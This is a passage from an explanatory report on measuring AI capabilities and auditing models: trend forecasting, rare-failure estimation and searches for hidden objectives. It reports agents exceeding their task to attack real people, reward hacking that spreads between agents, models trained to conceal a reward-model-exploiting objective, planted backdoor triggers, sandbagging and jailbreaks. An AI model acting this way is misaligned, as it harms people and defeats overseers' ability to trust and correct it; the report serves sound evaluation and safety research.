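| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. METR's estimate falls to 131 days when it counts only models since 2023, and to 89 days for models since 2024. Three doublings would take about 19, 13 or 9 months at these rates, so the choice of starting year alone can halve the estimated lead time.

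The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the new set lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. Anyone who compared the two figures could mistake the change of tasks for an acceleration.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model can cross a threshold much sooner than forecast. If a regulator had set a threshold of 12 hours when Opus 4.5 came out, the formula would have given a lead time of five months at 131 days per doubling, or seven and a half months at the older, slower rate. Opus 4.6 passed the threshold after two and a half months. Because models come out one at a time, one large improvement can carry the series past a threshold between two tests. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would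 reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. The bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the 12-hour figure alone was weak evidence that the new model was better.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift equals almost five months of growth. For a threshold set at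 a fixed number of hours, an estimated lead time of twelve months could therefore be about seven or seventeen months.

### Hacking, safeguards and guessing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking but requires models to succeed 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. At that rate, models would reach a threshold eight times the present level in 14 months instead of 24. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

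AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows a similar trend using a simpler measure. Models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. Neither measure shows how models would perform against a company that defends itself, because the task suite uses self-contained targets and AISI's larger simulated networks had no active defences.

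AISI also tracks how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards. Its testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, and CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that this now takes longer. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that protection varies substantially between developers and between types of misuse. The industry average could therefore improve while one developer's model remained easy to misuse.

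Behaviour is harder to forecast than ability because it need not change in a steady direction. One example is how often a model guesses. Testers can measure this by taking the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know.

A trend in this rate is easy to misread. Suppose an old model fails on 500 of 1,000 questions and guesses on 40 per cent of those, giving 200 wrong answers. Its successor fails on 300 and guesses on 60 per cent, giving 180. The guessing rate has risen even though there are fewer wrong answers. An auditor has to decide beforehand whether a rise in the guessing rate or in the number of wrong answers would count as a warning.

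Developers also publish repeated measurements of their own, which can cover work that outside testers such as METR and AISI never see. OpenAI, for example, has measured the length of the tasks that AI can complete in the company's own work. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this length, at 80 per cent success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. An outside tester with only a customer account could not have made this measurement. But OpenAI measured its own staff's work and chose what to publish, and the mix of tasks people give an agent may change as they learn what it can do.

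### Where to put the threshold

The formula needs a threshold in the same units as the test, and often nobody knows what that threshold should be. For example, many researchers want warning of a model that could replace a developer's own programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when this will happen, but they found it unclear what time horizon such a model would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

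The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes much more. An auditor who saw only the quick first increase would expect the second too soon.

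The test may also overstate what models can do in practice. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months, so a warning based on the chart could come well over a year too early. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

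These are good reasons not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI will take over office work. They matter less for misuse, because a criminal can run an attack a hundred times and needs it to work only once, whereas an employer needs reliably good work. A threshold based on 80 per cent success might therefore be much too high for misuse.

Auditors can get round this problem by measuring the difference a model makes to people's work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A regulator can more easily say what speed-up in research would be worrying than what time horizon would be. But this was a pilot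 with a single task, and each test requires paying people for a day's work, so testing every new model this way would be slow.

### Abilities that the tests do not bring out

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with the best tools, instructions and budget. It can be large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, when it ran in the standard software used for every developer's models. With a custom adapter, its score was nearly perfect, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that score as 99.9 per cent.

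Testing models with standard software keeps the comparison between them fair, which a trend line requires. A score from a tailored set-up gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve, so it is more useful for judging whether a model has reached a danger threshold. An auditor with enough time can report both scores.

To keep results comparable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models gained the most from the larger budget, so the gap between the capped results and what models can do is probably widening.

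A constant gap between measured and actual ability makes the trend line too low, and a widening gap also makes it too flat. Suppose the best model can manage two-hour attacks, but tests show only half that, or one hour. A year later, after three doublings, the best model can manage 16-hour attacks, but tests show only a quarter of that, or four hours. The auditor sees two doublings in a year and calculates a doubling time of six months instead of four. If the threshold is 32 hours, the auditor expects models to reach it in 18 months, but they will actually reach it in four.

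All this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that deliberately underperformed would widen the gap further, and more skilful prompting might not close it.

### Tests that become too easy

A test stops giving information once models get nearly everything right, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one both score close to 100 per cent. Researchers call this saturation, and it now happens quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, about fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI announced a score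 of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI continue its series of estimates, but it also means that models are tested under a restriction real attackers would not face.

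Estimates also become sensitive to an analyst's small decisions near the ceiling. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those for older models less. The data are also weakest for the long tasks that matter most for new models. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

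During 2026 METR lost much of its ability to set an upper limit on what Anthropic's best models could do. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. It judged the model "roughly on-trend", partly from information Anthropic supplied. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. In its summary of the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. When an outside tester's own tests are too easy for a model, it has to rely on the company it is examining, which can make the audit less independent as well as less precise.

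The obvious remedy is harder tests. A new version of METR's chart, released in November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to mark them, which is slower and less consistent than automatic scoring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' account of METR's results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

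### Leaked questions and missing series

Scores can also rise because a model has seen the questions. Test questions and their solutions often end up on the web and then in the training data. This may cause a false alarm or make a test seem saturated before it is. ExploitBench, for example, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, up from 78.5 per cent for OpenAI's previous leading model in this area. Because descriptions of old flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. New questions reduce the risk of leakage, but they make scores harder to compare over time, since nobody can be sure that they are exactly as hard as the old ones.

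Epoch AI keeps some FrontierMath problems secret from OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, but not to the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not, the opposite of what leakage would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions. The model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, but Tier 4 has so few problems that only a large leak would show up clearly.

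Even a good series of tests has gaps. METR does not promise to test every leading model, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those for which it had no time horizon. Incidents during testing can also interrupt a series. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests, which had internet access to match what an attacker would have, had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access. If those controls affect how well models do, later scores won't be fully comparable with earlier ones.

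That incident also illustrates a limit that improving an existing series of tests cannot remove. AISI's published trend measured how well models could hack. It did not measure how often they attacked someone they had not been told to attack, so it could not show whether such attacks were becoming more common. An auditor can start measuring this after the first incident, but needs results from several models to establish a trend.

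## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

Testers can plot a trend in hacking ability because models succeed often enough to measure. A rare failure, meaning a harmful behaviour that occurs in a very small share of uses, may not appear once in thousands of tests. How reassuring its absence is depends on the number of tests and on how often people use the model.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

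Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests that resemble those uses. Each test goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in a million uses, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But if people use the model 50 million times a day, the failure happens about 50 times daily.

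In practice the auditor doesn't know *p* and has to infer it from a run with no failures. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which at 50 million uses a day means up to 15,000 failures daily.

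Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, and measuring the rate takes far more. To get within about 10 per cent of the true figure, a tester needs to see roughly 100 failures. For a one-in-a-billion failure, that means about 100 billion runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Failures this rare can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-billion failure would occur two or three times a day.

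The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the grader, which is often another AI model, recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound assumes, too, that the tests are independent. Asking 100 questions 100 times each produces 10,000 answers but covers only 100 questions.

Repeating a question is still worthwhile because a model chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74 per cent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached only 64 per cent, a difference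 that could not be seen from a single answer per request.

### Targeted search and usage logs

The oldest way around the limit is targeted search, or red-teaming, which may quickly find failures that random testing would miss for years. This assumes that testers are searching in the right place. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it tries the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck.

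Auditors can estimate how often a failure happens in real use from usage logs, which record what people ask, but not from red-teaming. If an auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures, the same 3/*n* bound applies as before. Software that checked all 50 million of a day's conversations and found no failures would lower the bound to about three failures a day, provided it recognised every failure.

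Estimates from logs also depend on future use resembling past use, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses for a model. A new model has no logs, so Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from prompts sent to earlier models or running a small beta test. Because logs record failures only after they happen, they give early warning mainly when mild failures come before serious ones, or when someone spots a failure while few people are using the model.

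### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. A prompt that the model refuses may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and another may have a 1 in 100 chance. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they studied how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

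Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts. The worst prompt in a typical batch of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of all 1,000 has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. Testing ten times as many prompts has halved the exponent, from −4 to −2. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a 1 in 10 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 3. The auditor can forecast that some user will find a prompt that often produces a harmful answer, even if every test so far has ended in a refusal.

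The method uses extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst of *n* prompts, the method assumes that −ln(−ln *p*) rises linearly with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in their test set and extended it to larger *n*.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the group used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34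 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. For early warning, an overestimate is usually the safer mistake, although it can cause false alarms.

The group also forecast how likely an AI assistant would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given different instructions about its role. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most for early warning, where no tested instruction had yet made such an answer the more likely choice.

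Most of the misuse forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out all the other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used 30 per cent of them to forecast the worst cases among the rest. The forecasts were close, but they covered a set only a little more than twice as large as the tested one, which is much easier than forecasting for a set a hundred times larger.

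Both studies drew their test prompts and "deployment" prompts from the same source, so neither shows how accurate the forecasts would be if users started sending different kinds of prompts.

### Making failures more common

Measuring how likely a question is to elicit a rare failure can require asking it thousands of times. Importance sampling reduces the number of queries needed by making the failure artificially common and then correcting the estimate accordingly.

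Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 tries. The auditor alters a copy of the model so that it gives one in every 10 tries, on average. For each harmful answer, the auditor calculates how many times more likely the alteration made that answer. If the factor is always 1,000, each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 50 of the copy's 500 answers will be harmful, and together they count as 0.05 failures in 500 tries, or 1 in 10,000. With the original model, an auditor would see no failures in 500 tries about 95 per cent of the time.

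Angell and colleagues made their altered copies of the models by adding to the activations a pattern associated with harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from plain sampling. An auditor needs access to the weights to use this method.

Importance sampling assumes that the altered copy fails in all the ways the original does. If the original has two ways of giving a harmful answer and the copy almost always uses one of them, the estimate will usually omit the other and be too low. The auditor may not notice, because the samples will be consistent with one another.

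Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the altered copy to produce the failure while penalising it for differing too much from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate the true probability of these events. With 128 samples per estimate, plain sampling would have found none of the rarest events for the small model GPT-2. The method's estimates for those events were rough, with an error that stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95 per cent of repeated runs, on average.

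Liu and colleagues estimate rare failures without changing the model. They pause it partway through many answers, group similar ones using its internal state, and divide the remaining computation about equally among the groups. Unusual beginnings, some of which lead to harmful answers, therefore get more computation than they would by chance, and the estimates are weighted to correct for this. An auditor can also reuse the samples after broadening the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues did so in one test, their estimates were off by 1 to 14 per cent, while those from two methods that favour a specific failure were off by about 60 per cent.

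### Estimating from a model's internals

All these sampling methods need to produce some failures, which is practically impossible for some systems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a program that scrambles its input with a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's output as random. Wu and Hilton wanted to make similar estimates for language models.

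One method records a model's final activations on 65,536 random inputs. It splits each record into a part that pushes the model towards a chosen word and a part that contains everything else, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial records. The method estimates the probability of the word as the share of these records that would produce it. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true of real models.

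Wu and Hilton tested the new method on tiny language models with one, two or four layers. They chose words that the models produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates by running 4.3 billion inputs for each model and type of text. The new method was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

That ranking depended partly on the scoring formula, which could not handle an estimate of zero. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a formula that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest words, while the internals method overestimated their probabilities. An auditor who relied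 on importance sampling might declare a model safe when it wasn't.

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new method that breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones. For example, nine successive steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up a one-in-a-billion event. The method moves through possible activations step by step, keeping those that come closest to producing the word. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older internals method but more scattered. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older one did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in an audit for catastrophic risks.

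| Source | Models | Rarest events checked | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One to four layers | 1 in a billion | Lower error with the same budget |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open chat models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | 1 in a billion | Not the focus; compared estimators with one another |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
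| Liu and colleagues | Story-writing model with 33 million parameters | About 1 in 80,000 | About twofold |

Researchers have checked the one-in-a-billion estimates only on small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a word. Checking them on a frontier model would take billions of runs, each much more expensive. The failures people worry about most, such as an agent deleting a company's data after hours of work, are also much harder to define and recognise than the appearance of a word.

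### When the tests differ from use

More tests reduce the uncertainty due to chance. They do nothing about a difference between the tests and real use.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's uses are long sessions in which it works as an agent, and that it fails in 1 in 1,000 of these and never in other uses. At 50 million uses a day, it fails 500 times a day. An auditor runs ten million tests, all of them short conversations, and sees no failures. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound of 15 failures a day, far below the true 500, and more tests of the same kind would only lower the bound. But 5,000 tests of long sessions would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

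The difference can be subtler than that between a chat and a long session. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million tries. For one rewording, the figure was 28 per cent. An auditor who used only the first wording would have reported almost no risk.

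Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input at least a small chance of appearing. But the wider the range, the rarer the dangerous inputs become, and the more the auditor has to rely on estimation methods that nobody has yet shown to work on large models. A backdoor is an extreme case, since an auditor could run billions of tests without including its trigger.

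### The best answer and the consistent answer

Some failures are common enough to find easily, but most tests give the model only one chance to show them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, measured how models perform when they have to be right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

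The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, these five averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. When one success within a group was enough, all five scored 100 per cent, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between this best-case score and the consistent score ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

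A model's success rate drops when it must be right every time, partly because of simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89 per cent of the time. Likewise, if a filter has a 97 per cent chance of stopping each independent attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Auditors testing for misuse should therefore report a model's best result over many tries, and those testing for reliability should report how often it succeeds on all of them.

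The scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, which made the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, so an auditor who tested only text would have missed most of them. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

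### Failures that spread among agents

The formula for detecting a failure assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. This assumption can be wrong when AI agents work together and see each other's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

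Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that produced the answer it was set to accept, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone.

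Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their previous submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record may have encouraged them by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing them how to do it.

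Agents could also start cheating without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated. The cause, Vaid found, was a single sentence telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. Tests of single agents would therefore have missed the problem unless the instructions included that sentence.

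To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent set up to cheat in every round. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, no other agent copied the cheat. The spread depends heavily on the task, and Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test.

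The rate of cheating also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so an auditor can't assume a developer's models will behave well in every team.

Rare failures are more harmful and harder to predict when they spread from one agent to others. Suppose each of 256 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cheating on its own. An auditor who tests agents one at a time would expect one agent to cheat in about every 39 runs of the whole group. If the first cheat leads 30 per cent of the other agents to follow, about 39 runs out of 40 will still have no cheating, but about 77 agents will cheat in the remaining run.

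Vaid recommends that evaluations of frontier models let agents see the graded work of other agents. Testing this way takes more agents, because agents that influence each other are not independent tests. A network of 256 agents is closer to one test than to 256. Even if all 12 of Vaid's networks had stayed free of copied cheating, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of an outbreak in the next one would have been 22 per cent.

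## Searching for hidden objectives and planted behaviour

A latent failure can escape thousands of tests because it may happen every time under one condition and never under any other. Suppose a model writes sound code when its instructions give the year as 2026 but inserts a security flaw when they give 2027. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests in December 2026, all using the correct date, will see no failures. The 3/*n* rule then puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which is true in December, but in January the rate rises to 100 per cent. A single test with the year set to 2027 would have revealed the flaw.

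The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* encouraged extreme acts on behalf of a particular politician in about 70 per cent of conversations that met the planted condition, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not. To find such a behaviour, an auditor has to guess the condition or find a trace of it in the model's internals or training data. An auditor who finds nothing cannot be sure that the model has no planted behaviour, because they may have looked in the wrong place.

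### A game with a known answer

Auditing games avoid this uncertainty by having one team plant a hidden behaviour in a model, so that the correct answer is known. Other teams then try to find the behaviour without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes the best-known game.

The hidden objective of the model built by Marks's group was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that grades answers during post-training in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of helping the user. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group trained this objective in. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases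 of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that end with a film recommendation. Further training then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and for hiding that it did so. According to the documents, reward models also gave very low scores to any answer that admitted such flaws, so hiding them served the objective too.

Marks's group left a few biases out of the second stage of training, but the replicated model exploited them anyway. A model that had only learned a list of habits would not have done so, which suggests that this one had learned something closer to a goal of getting high scores.

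*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different kinds of access investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective. Conversation alone was a poor way to look for it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports a zero success rate for direct questioning under realistic conditions. An auditor could easily notice the chocolate and the films, but the model would not explain them. In the replication, an auditor asked why the model had stated a figure both as a percentage and as odds. Before its concealment training, the model attributed this to a bias in reward models, but afterwards it replied that this was just a helpful way to express probabilities.

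Some indirect techniques did better. When Marks's group had the model write the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When the model completed a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent did. At that rate, an auditor who took 20 samples would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one clue. But both techniques almost entirely failed on the replicated model, which was trained in the same three stages but with a different base model and a simpler method of rewarding answers. An auditor who had tried the techniques only on the first model would have overestimated how well they would work on the second.

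The replication also used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into thousands of "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. One feature became active both when the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film or adding pointless decimals, and when it processed the documents about biases. The feature therefore links habits that look unrelated in the model's outputs. The replication did not include an auditing game, however, so nobody knows whether auditors would have noticed and understood this feature.

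### Automated auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. There are also too few expert auditors to produce reliable statistics. AI agents can replay the same game any number of times without remembering the answer, so researchers can give them different tools and count how often each tool helps.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, reports that an investigator agent solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data. The benefit of searching the training data may be specific to this game,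 because the data included documents about the biases the model exploited, whereas an objective that arises by accident comes with no such description.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the suspicious conversations. Anthropic had used the Marks game while developing its investigator, so the 42 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the investigator's performance.

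AuditBench is a much larger collection, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, invented citations on AI safety, or uncritical praise that only Anthropic's researchers receive. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour either through documents that describe it or through example conversations that show it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore has four models, one for each combination of these methods.

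The investigator agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
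| Starting the model's answer for it, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, which seems to contradict the earlier result that such access was key. But how well a tool works depends heavily on how the model acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and there no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The white-box tools raised the average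 success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models and lowered it on both groups with stronger concealment training.

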